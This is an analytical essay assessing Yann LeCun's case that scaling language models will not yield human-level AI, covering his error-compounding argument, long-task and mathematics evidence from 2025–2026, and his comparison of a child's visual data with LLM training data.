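# Yann LeCun's case against scaling language models to human-level AI

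## What LeCun claims about language models, and what he does not

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who in the late 1980s built the convolutional neural network, a design that still underlies much of computer vision. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He spent twelve years at Meta, first as founding director of its AI research lab and later as chief AI scientist, and now chairs a startup, AMI Labs. For several years he has argued that the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are useful products but will not reach human-level intelligence.

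### How the models work

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns mainly by predicting text, which it processes and generates as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the opening "The bottle fell off the", the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, high for "table" and low for "Tuesday". The software picks a token, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. This process is called autoregressive generation because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. In slides for a March 2024 talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that typical models had 1 billion to 500 billion parameters and were trained on one to two trillion tokens.

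This kind of training needs no human labels, because the correct next token is already in the text. The network predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the correct token gets a higher probability next time. This is a form of self-supervised learning, which LeCun was advocating well before chatbots became popular. He had hoped to see it succeed on video. In *Learning Abstractions*, an interview for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he admits to being surprised that such a simple form of prediction works so well for text.

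After that, developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. People rate the model's answers, or a program tests them if the task has a checkable result, as code and mathematical proofs do. The training then adjusts the model towards answers that scored well.

LeCun thinks all of this leaves out a world model, by which he means a model that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. A machine with one could test a plan in simulation before acting on it.

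Whether LLMs lack world models is disputed, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes experimental evidence on both sides. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT-style network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that its internal activity represented the board. That comes fairly close to LeCun's definition of a world model, since a move is an action and a board is a state. In a more recent study, researchers trained transformers (the type of network inside LLMs) to give almost flawless driving directions for New York City, and found that the internal map was full of impossible routes.

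### The case for scaling

Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, data and computation while keeping the basic method. Wollowski (2024), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a set of teaching slides on a LeCun paper of the same name, lists three quantities that mainly determine an LLM's performance: the number of parameters, the amount of data and the number of training iterations. Advocates of scaling start from the measured finding that increasing any of these improves the model along regular curves, which researchers call scaling laws. A laboratory can use these curves to get some idea of the result before spending a great deal of money.

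Another argument for scaling is historical. General methods that rely on large amounts of computation have usually beaten methods that build in human ideas about how thinking works, a pattern the AI researcher Rich Sutton named the Bitter Lesson. If the pattern holds, waiting for a clever new architecture is a mistake. The Decoder reports that Adam Brown, a Google physicist who has debated LeCun, also draws a comparison with evolution, where a simple rule applied at enormous scale can produce great complexity.

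Nando de Freitas, then head of research at DeepMind, made the boldest statement of the view in May 2022, when he wrote "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" in a post that The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* reproduces. The post also calls for smarter memory, more kinds of data and faster sampling, so even de Freitas meant more than size by "scale". Company leaders have since made similarly bold forecasts. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in January 2026 that models would reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years.

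The most persuasive argument for scaling language models is that they keep improving. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 350 AI-generated mathematical results (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026). The following month Anthropic's model Claude, working with Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Zvi calls the most famous problem in mathematics (*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). These results are evidence against the view that LLMs would stall on hard reasoning.

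Transformer attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a method added to next-token prediction. An advocate of scaling can still fairly credit scaling for this progress, because the added training also improves with more computation. LeCun can fairly reply that developers had to add something. Which reply matters depends on exactly what he was denying.

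### Three claims behind one slogan

LeCun's public remarks tend to be short and rude, and they run together three claims of very different strength:

- Scaling a pure LLM will not produce human-level AI. (A pure LLM only generates token after token, with no search over candidate answers and no separate checker.)
- An LLM with search, reinforcement learning and tools will not get there either.
- LLMs have no place in whatever system does get there.

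LeCun's claim about pure LLMs has changed little since at least 2022. In June of that year he posted a long position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), which proposes a different architecture. Its position on scaling, in Wollowski's summary, is that there is a limit to what scaling can achieve. In an interview that September for ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he said "We should scale" and that any system with common sense would be big, but he called scaling "necessary, but not sufficient".

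The tone then hardened. In slides from July 2023, LeCun (2023) called autoregressive LLMs "doomed" and said they could not be fixed without a major redesign, arguing partly that errors accumulate from token to token. In a May 2025 interview, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". The word "just" limits this statement to the weakest of the three claims.

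That claim now matters least, because the leading laboratories no longer rely on pure LLMs. The current debate is about LLMs with additions, and LeCun's position on those is harder to piece together.

LeCun was dismissive of reward early on. His 2022 paper describes machines driven by built-in objectives rather than external rewards. In the ZDNET interview, he argued against David Silver, the DeepMind researcher associated with the thesis that reward is enough, and said that better methods would reduce reinforcement learning to a "cherry on the cake". He thinks most learning comes from watching the world, with trial and error adding a little at the end.

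LeCun concedes more about search. In LeCun and Manyika, he says that some current systems are "no longer pure LLMs", because they generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best. He regards that as the right idea in "a very primitive form", but objects that these systems search among strings of tokens rather than in an abstract space that leaves out irrelevant detail. He also doubts that the training generalises. A computer can check a program or a proof, he argues, but most questions need a human judge, and there will always be a long tail of questions that nobody trained for.

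LeCun said in April 2026 that almost no LLM agents, which use tools and take actions, can predict the results of what they do. He called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). So he does hold the claim about extended LLMs, but as a judgement about the additions developers have made so far. If somebody attached a learned world model to an LLM and had the combination plan with it, LeCun would presumably count that as a success for his own programme, while OpenAI would presumably count it as a better LLM. No result could settle the dispute unless both sides agreed in advance on what still counts as an LLM.

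On 12 October 2026, six days after OpenAI's mathematical release, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that current AI merely replays knowledge that humanity has accumulated, "except" in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). The exception is large, but it is consistent with his earlier remarks to Manyika, in which he singled out the same two fields as the ones where a machine can check its own output.

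The evidence suggests that LeCun sees a possible place for LLMs in the final system, although his slogans most suggest the opposite. In 2023 he wrote that LLMs are an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI. He also likes to say that the field has built a ladder and wants to go to the moon, and nobody puts a ladder in a rocket. The headline of his 2022 ZDNET interview said that most of today's approaches "will never lead to true intelligence", but Marcus (2022) noted in *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?* that this was the headline's wording and not a quotation. In the interview, LeCun said that giant token-predicting models "may be a component of a future intelligent system" and that they were "missing essential pieces". His colleagues at Meta acted on much the same view in 2025, when they joined their video model to an LLM so that it could answer questions about clips.

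His later interviews mostly praise LLMs as products, which is a weaker compliment. Still, nothing in them withdraws the 2022 remark.

### The quarrel over "general"

LeCun told Manyika there was "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. But he rejects the name artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

LeCun argues that human intelligence is not general. Evolution fitted it to the tasks that kept our species alive, and we are often bad at other tasks. In LeCun and Manyika, he points out that a $30 gadget can beat its owner at chess. He also thinks no system could be fully general, because he concludes from the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning that any learner can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. He therefore uses "human-level AI" for a system with all the capabilities of humans. He uses "advanced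 machine intelligence", or AMI, for the kind of intelligence found in animals and people, which need not reach the human level.

In a post replying to LeCun in December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but that the human brain is general in the sense that it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun replied that they disagreed largely about vocabulary, and that what a brain could do with unlimited resources is little evidence of what it does efficiently.

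LeCun seems right that his disagreement with Hassabis is mostly about words. Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialise, and LeCun accepts that machines will match humans in every domain. Neither point bears on whether scaling an LLM is the way to build such machines.

The choice of word affects when people declare the goal reached. In July 2026 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson said in an exchange with LeCun that AI had already passed a common-sense notion of AGI. That is reasonable if the standard is broad competence at intellectual work, but false by LeCun's standard, which is every capability that humans have. In the same month, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026), LeCun told a Paris conference that there are no domestic robots or fully self-driving cars, and that no machine can do what a ten-year-old can.

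Hassabis and LeCun agreed more about the models of early 2026 than their argument suggests. Kahn reports that at Davos that January, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI and said one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. The gaps he listed included long-term memory and planning, which LeCun also names. They disagree about how to fill those gaps. Hassabis, who leads the development of Gemini, expects to build on such models and gives even odds of AGI within the decade, while LeCun wants a different foundation.

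### AMI Labs and the forecasts

LeCun confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. He said that Mark Zuckerberg had supported his research, but that the company had become focused on catching up on LLMs, and that the first uses of world models would be in factories and engines, which are not Meta's business. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is based in Paris. Its chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, from the health-technology firm Nabla. In December 2025 it was reported to be seeking about €500 million (Smith, 2025, *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*), and by the following spring it had raised over $1 billion. LeCun held his views on LLMs long before he had a company to fund, but he now has a financial interest in being right about them, just as Amodei has a financial interest in the opposite view.

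LeCun has put dates on two predictions. The more cautious one is about his own research programme. He told an audience at Brown in April 2026 that, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced within five years, by 2031, that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it.

The other prediction is much bolder. In a 2026 podcast summarised in French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, he predicted that the industry would recognise the shift away from LLMs by early 2027. The industry has made some moves in his direction. Google DeepMind has a team working on world models, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. Yet *Transformer* also reports that most leading researchers agreed that more data and computation will keep improving the present models in the near term. LeBrun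 predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. If the industry's recognition amounts to that kind of relabelling, LeCun's forecast could come true without being much evidence about LLMs.

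## Does generating text token by token rule out reasoning and planning?

LeCun's best-known argument against language models fits on one slide. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT that July, drew a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Each time the model picks a token, there is some probability e that it steps outside the smaller tree. If e is the same at every step and there is no way back, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

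P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

LeCun concluded that the answers go wrong exponentially fast, and that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Small error rates compound quickly. If the error rate per token, e, is 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct with probability 0.37, and a 1,000-token answer with probability 0.00004. If e is 0.0001, the 1,000-token answer is correct with probability 0.90. The probability falls to one half at roughly 0.69/e tokens, which is 69 tokens for the first model and about 6,900 for the second. A lower error rate therefore allows longer answers, but the probability of a correct answer still falls with length. Today's models can write tens of thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and at 10,000 tokens the second model's probability of being correct is 0.37.

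The algebra is fine. The trouble lies in treating e as one fixed number and in ruling out any way back.

### What the formula leaves out

The chance of error varies from token to token. After "the Prime Minister of the United", almost any model will write "Kingdom", whereas choosing which lemma to try in a proof is hard. If a 1,000-token answer contains ten hard choices, each with a 1% chance of error, and the rest is nearly automatic, the answer will be correct about 90% of the time. Its reliability depends mainly on the number of hard choices, which may grow much more slowly than the number of tokens.

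Multiplying the probabilities is legitimate whether or not errors are independent, as long as e means the chance of going wrong given that everything so far is right. The mistake is to use one average e for every question. Suppose a model understands half of its questions and makes no errors on them, but misunderstands the other half and gets 2% of the tokens wrong in those answers. Its average error rate is 1%, so the formula gives it a 0.00004 chance of producing 1,000 tokens without an error, when the actual chance is about one half.

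The argument's most important omission is that mistakes can be corrected. An LLM, like a person doing a calculation, can write that an earlier step was wrong and redo it. Suppose a correct line of reasoning goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, and a wrong one gets fixed with probability 0.2. In the long run, errors and fixes must happen equally often. If c is the long-run probability that the reasoning is correct at a given step, then 0.01c = 0.2(1 − c), so c = 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. The probability comes close to this level within about twenty steps and stays there however long the answer gets.

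LeCun could answer that his tree already allows for this, since a sequence that recovers from a mistake was never outside the set of correct answers. That is a fair reading of the slide, but it means that e measures only how often the model makes a mistake and never recovers, which could be far smaller than how often it makes any mistake. The formula doesn't determine how much smaller, so we would need to test how well models notice their own mistakes.

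A separate checker helps even when the model doesn't detect its own errors. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 500 independent attempts include at least one success 99% of the time (1 − 0.99^500), and the checker can pick it out. Checking an answer in pieces takes far fewer tokens. For the 1,000-token answer with e = 0.01, generating whole answers until one passes takes about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million tokens. If the checker can test each block of 100 tokens as it arrives, and the model retries only the blocks that fail, the expected total is about 2,700 tokens. Both methods depend on a reliable checker, and a model with a checker is no longer a pure LLM.

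### Fixed computation and the missing search

Another argument in the same slides holds up better. An LLM passes every token through the same stack of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to answer with only yes or no, it does as much computation per token to decide whether 7 is prime as to decide whether a 300-digit number is. LeCun contrasted this with people, who can reason for as many steps as they need.

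This objection is correct for a model that must answer at once. Written-out reasoning largely removes it, because each token of working brings another pass through the network, and later passes can use the earlier tokens. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that an idealised transformer allowed a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Fixed computation per token is therefore not a barrier in principle, but the theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them.

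However, writing out more reasoning makes n larger, and according to the compounding argument, a larger n makes a correct answer less likely. A model therefore gains from thinking at length only if it corrects errors faster than it makes them.

LeCun also complained to Manyika that "there's no search in a pure LLM," whereas planning means considering several courses of action and choosing the one with the best predicted result. He described the remedy using the example of chess and Go programs, in which one component proposes promising moves and another evaluates the positions they lead to. This lets the program prune a tree of possibilities that would otherwise grow exponentially. He said the basic idea dates from the 1960s.

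Written-out reasoning also makes it harder to separate pure LLMs from systems that search. A model can try one approach to a problem, write that it failed and try another, all in a single stream of tokens and without a second network. This is a slow form of search, but the model is still only generating tokens autoregressively when it answers. LeCun's remark that systems which search are "no longer pure LLMs" fits those that generate many candidates and select among them. It fits a model that searches within a single stream less well, unless he counts the reinforcement learning that taught it to backtrack as making it a different kind of system.

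### How models do on long tasks

When LeCun gave his talk, the evidence supported him. His slide cited Dziri and colleagues (2023), whose *Faith and Fate* tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, all of which require many steps that depend on earlier ones. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. Training GPT-3 on worked examples helped with problem sizes it had seen but did little for larger ones. *Faith and Fate* attributed the failures to models matching fragments of computations from training, which let early mistakes spread.

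Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models' ability to carry out a plan separately from their ability to devise one. They gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to look up a word at each turn and add its number to a running total. Because the plan and the facts were both supplied, any failure was in execution. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and it fell faster when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Larger models were no less prone to this effect. For models that answered directly, the problem was therefore worse in one respect than in LeCun's formula, because e rose after a mistake.

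Models trained to reason before answering mostly avoided the effect. GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in one go, against 432 for the next best model. The paper also used LeCun's own compounding formula to argue for scaling. If a model can manage about 0.69/e steps, where e is its error rate per step, then cutting that rate from 1% to 0.1% extends its limit from 69 steps to 693. An improvement that looks trivial on a short test is therefore a tenfold gain on long ones.

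In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) went much further with a weaker model. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving discs between pegs, with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of finishing without an error would be effectively zero. Meyerson and colleagues used a fresh call of a small model for each move, discarded malformed answers, and kept sampling until one move led the others by three votes. The system made every move correctly, which refutes the idea that errors must accumulate. But it was told the strategy in advance, so the experiment did not test whether LLMs can plan.

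Tasks closer to real work also require the model to decide what to do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it estimated around 50 minutes for the best model and found that this figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By February 2026 its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than ten hours, with a wide margin of error because the test had few tasks that long. This means that e in the formula, measured per minute of human work, had fallen more than tenfold in a year.

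### The mathematics of 2026

In his 2023 slides, LeCun listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things autoregressive LLMs were not good for, along with using tools such as calculators and search engines. This was a reasonable description of the models of the time. The 2026 results in mathematics are the hardest test of whether the limits he described are permanent.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how closely the count of prime numbers follows a simple estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 after months of work with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), there was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

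The proof is correct. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, after dozens of people had compiled the code and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement. Several separately written proof checkers accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that a second program also checked all 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on and found no errors.

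By LeCun's formula, a model writing 17 million lines with no chance of correction would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have even odds of getting them all right. Nobody thinks Claude is that accurate. Lean rejects a step that does not follow, so Claude can rewrite it before building on it. The proof is therefore an example of a checker catching errors, and also of the tool use that LeCun listed as a weakness.

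In a letter that Zvi quotes at length, Alpöge shares the credit for the reasoning with Claude. Alpöge saw that two ideas might combine in a simplified setting and steered the work towards the matching situation in the full problem. From there, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested the length of a chain of constructions central to the argument, one of the steps that most astonished Alpöge.

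Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, emphasizes the human contribution and argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. That may be true of this proof, but new mathematics does not always require human guidance. Torres cites a comparison in *Quanta Magazine* between Alpöge's months of guiding Claude and the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are better evidence about planning because the model had to find the approach by itself.

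### LeCun's replies

LeCun can say that none of this came from a pure LLM. That is true of a proof built using a checker, and he had drawn the distinction before the results arrived. But it makes his 2023 prediction, that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign, hard to judge. The industry has since trained models on checkable tasks and added checkers. He was right if those changes amount to a major redesign, but wrong if they are additions to the same token-predicting network, which is how most people would describe them.

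LeCun's objection that searching among strings of tokens is primitive is about efficiency. A 250,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis might seem to support it, but the search that found the proof would still have worked. The objection would become serious if the inefficiency put important problems out of reach, or if a system of the kind LeCun proposes did the same work with much less computation.

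His best reply is the exception he makes for mathematics and programming, where a machine can check its own output. In a proof, rules also fix the result of each step, so the machine can predict exactly what its action will do. Marcus similarly points out that the work relied not only on Lean but also on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years, and that nothing comparable exists for medicine or business. There is some evidence that checking matters even within mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retracting, while several without one had.

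Some of the people most alarmed by the proof agree with LeCun that these methods work where results can be tested. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime commentator on AI risk whom Zvi quotes, expects them to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. He and LeCun disagree about how much of the world is testable. LeCun thinks most questions need a human judge, while Yudkowsky thinks the testable part is already large enough to be dangerous.

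### The exchanges with Brown and Wang

LeCun had changed how he defended his position by the time he debated Adam Brown, around when he left Meta. Brown argued that models were solving Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and he saw no sign of progress levelling off. He also cited studies of the networks' internals, which suggested that they had developed pathways for arithmetic that nobody programmed. As The Decoder reports it, LeCun granted that LLMs have superhuman knowledge in text form, and he did not reply that errors would compound. He argued that predicting tokens works because a dictionary is finite, whereas the physical world is continuous and no model can list the probabilities of everything that might happen next in a video.

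That may well be true, but it does not address Brown's claim, which was about reasoning in language. Even if token prediction suits language and fails on video, that does not settle how far reasoning in language can go. Developments over the following year supported Brown on that point.

Much the same happened after the Riemann proof. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving soon and that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). LeCun replied that an AI that still cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*). The Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026) carries what seems to be a fuller version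 of the same reply, but presents it as a response to Elon Musk, who had welcomed everyone to the singularity.

Whoever it was aimed at, the retort is a good objection to the word "superintelligence", if that means beating people at everything, but it doesn't support the argument about tokens. LeCun's 2023 slides included both the example of a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours and the complaint about reasoning and mathematics. By November 2026 he still used the driving example but had dropped the complaint about mathematics. In remarks reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, he even treated success in mathematics as part of the puzzle, asking why systems that win Olympiads cannot do housework.

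### Which version of the claim survives

None of this supports the strongest version of the argument, that LLMs have no place in a human-level system, and LeCun's own designs contradict it. In the slides where he called autoregressive LLMs "doomed", he also sketched a dialogue system in which a planner works out the content of an answer and an autoregressive LLM puts it into words.

The claim that scaling a pure LLM will not be enough to reach human-level AI is still plausible. A model that has to answer at once is limited by the fixed amount of computation it can do, and the strongest results of 2025 and 2026 all used something beyond next-token prediction. But the (1 − e)^n argument does not establish even this modest claim, because it assumes that a model cannot correct an error later in the same stream of tokens.

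LeCun is right about the systems that laboratories now build only if his claim about extended LLMs is true, and the token arguments don't establish that claim. Each is based on something that a bare text generator lacks, but developers have found a way to supply it, at least where answers are easy to check. His case against these systems has to rest on what they cannot learn about the physical world from text.

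## Does a child take in more data than a language model?

LeCun's case about the physical world starts from a piece of arithmetic. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.76 × 10^7 seconds, and about two million nerve fibres run from the eyes to the brain. In slides for a January 2024 talk at the University of Washington, LeCun assumed that each fibre carries about 10 bytes a second, which makes 20 megabytes a second in all:

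2 × 10^6 fibres × 10 bytes/s × 5.76 × 10^7 s ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

He compared this with an LLM trained on 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much text. He concluded that the child had seen "50 times more data". At Harvard that March, LeCun added that a child takes in more data than the LLM within 300 hours, or about a month of waking life.

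The gap has since nearly closed. By September 2025, LeCun (2025) had cut his estimate of the rate to 1 byte a second per fibre, which lowers the child's total to about 1.1 × 10^14 bytes. Training sets had grown, and he now gave the LLM 3 × 10^13 tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. The child was still ahead on his slide, but only by about a quarter. LeCun (2026) used the same totals that April, and in Paris in July he described the two as "about the same amount", according to The Next Web. Larger training sets narrowed the gap by a factor of 4.5, and his lower estimate of what the eye transmits narrowed it by a factor of ten.

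The lower rate is the better estimate. In 2006 a team led by the neuroscientist Kristin Koch estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, which is roughly 2.5 megabytes a second for both eyes. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* checks LeCun's figures and also gets a rate near 2 megabytes a second.

LeCun concludes from the new numbers, as he did from the old ones, that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. But equal volumes of data don't show that either source lacks anything. To reach his conclusion, he has to assume that bytes measure useful information, that text leaves out what vision teaches, and that the volume of data explains what a child can do.

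### Bytes and useful information

A child who stares at the ceiling for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes of data at LeCun's lower rate, as much as the text of some 16,000 novels, but learns almost nothing from it. Lex Fridman raised a similar objection on his podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), saying that language is already heavily compressed and holds more information per byte. LeCun replied that the environment is much richer than what people can express in language, and that most human knowledge comes from interacting with it.

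LeCun has a better reply, which *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) lists among his points. He says that video is more redundant than text, but that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. This is true, because a network can learn to predict a hidden part of its input only if the rest contains clues. A perfectly compressed file looks like random noise and has nothing in it to predict. When a ball rolls behind a sofa and comes out the other side, a network can predict the later frames from the early ones, and it should learn this kind of regularity.

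The reply shows that video can still be a source of learning, but it weakens the byte count as a measure of how much a child learns. If a child learns from a dropped cup that unsupported things fall, the thousandth dropped cup teaches far less than the first, though it delivers as many bytes.

Other ways of counting give very different answers. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024, from tasks such as typing and memory contests, that human behaviour expresses only about 10 bits of information a second. Over a four-year-old's waking life that comes to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's lower figure. This estimate covers only what people do, and a child surely learns things it never acts on, so 72 megabytes is not the right total either. But a lead of one quarter means nothing when two defensible measures differ by a factor of a million.

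Text can also hold the results of observations that no child could make. Brodsky, in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from retinal images to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. Russell was criticising deep learning, which he thinks has done nothing similar. But the equations fit in a few lines of a textbook, and a model trained on them benefits from the observations behind them.

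### What text leaves out

People born blind learn to speak and reason without any of this visual data, so they are the obvious test of whether intelligence needs it. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind child who even used the verb "look", to mean exploring with the hands. A comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that anyone comparing LLMs with human senses should put blind and deafblind people on the same chart.

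According to Brodsky, LeCun answered that blind children get their data through touch. This is a good defence of his view that intelligence has to be grounded in some reality, which he told Fridman could be simulated. But he calculated a child's data intake from the fibres of the optic nerves alone, so the answer does not defend that calculation.

In January 2022, on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, LeCun gave an example of something he thought text could not teach. Anyone can see that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, but he believed that no text anywhere explains this, so even a hypothetical GPT-5000 would never learn it. GPT-4 appeared fourteen months later, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in 2024 that it handles such questions easily.

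By then LeCun's example was on the internet, so the answer could have been in a model's training data. But models also correctly answer variations, such as a cup on a tray or a dog on a moving cart, and the likelier explanation is that they learn from what text implies without stating. Stories about trays, ships and removal vans imply that things move with whatever they rest on, and a network will predict the next word of those stories better if it learns that rule. LeCun could still plausibly say that answering a question about a table is much easier than predicting, from sight, how far a particular glass will slide, but that is a narrower claim than the one he made.

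His comparison also leaves out the pictures and video that developers now use to train their leading models. It describes a text-only model, unlike most of those in use today. In the March 2024 interview he dismissed the visual extensions of LLMs as "basically hacks", saying that developers did not train them on video and that they had no grasp of intuitive physics. But Google has trained its Gemini models on video as well as text since the first version.

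### Whether volume explains the child

According to the January 2024 slides, people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes. If the problem were a shortage of visual data, developers could have solved it years ago. Nobody thinks V-JEPA 2, a video model from LeCun's own programme, matches a four-year-old, although Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video, some 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) puts the training total at over 1.73 million hours.

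Children also learn language from far less text and speech than language models do. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 500 billion tokens. LeCun can explain this by everything else the child has seen and touched, but inheritance explains it just as well. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, which is far too little to store a lifetime of experience but plenty for the layout of a brain and some good rules for learning.

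Many developmental psychologists think babies are born with, or very soon develop, specialised systems for reasoning about objects, space and number, which they call core knowledge. If they are right, a child's understanding of objects comes partly from evolution, and a network might not acquire it from video, however much it is trained on. LeCun and his colleagues at Meta tested whether a network could learn about objects without core knowledge.

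### Intuitive physics from video

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from research on infants. A baby tends to look longer at an event that breaks its expectations, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The team showed pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, to V-JEPA, a network that predicts an abstract summary of the missing part of a video instead of its pixels. They measured how far its prediction was from what happened next and treated this error as a measure of surprise. V-JEPA passed if the error was larger for the impossible video.

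Guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, which uses simple computer-generated scenes, 66% on a second benchmark, GRASP, and 62% on a third, InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, barely beat untrained networks. Two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also barely beat them, although they took a different test in which they had to say in words which video was impossible. V-JEPA did well on object permanence, the fact that things still exist when hidden, but no better than an untrained network on collisions.

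Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can learn intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. They also found that 128 hours of distinct video, replayed many times, was enough for a system to score at least 70% on every IntPhys property they considered. A four-year-old has been awake 125 times as long. If so little video is enough, the volume of a child's visual data cannot explain why the child understands objects.

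The 98% result did not hold on a harder test. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) used realistic scenes in which the camera often moves and objects pass out of sight for longer. They ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported each model's best result, so a score slightly above 50% means very little.

| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
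| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B, a video generator | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| Humans | – | 96.4% |

The older column also weakens the original comparison, because a generator from outside LeCun's programme nearly matches V-JEPA 2 there.

Training on more natural data did not help either. Su and colleagues trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. In their tests, V-JEPA 2, trained on 1.73 million hours of video, scored 52%, and a model trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%. The children's recordings cover only about 3% of a four-year-old's waking life, and a camera does not record what the child feels or is trying to do. Su and colleagues suspect that the missing ingredient is the link between what a child does and what it sees, which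 would fit LeCun's view that a world model has to predict the results of actions.

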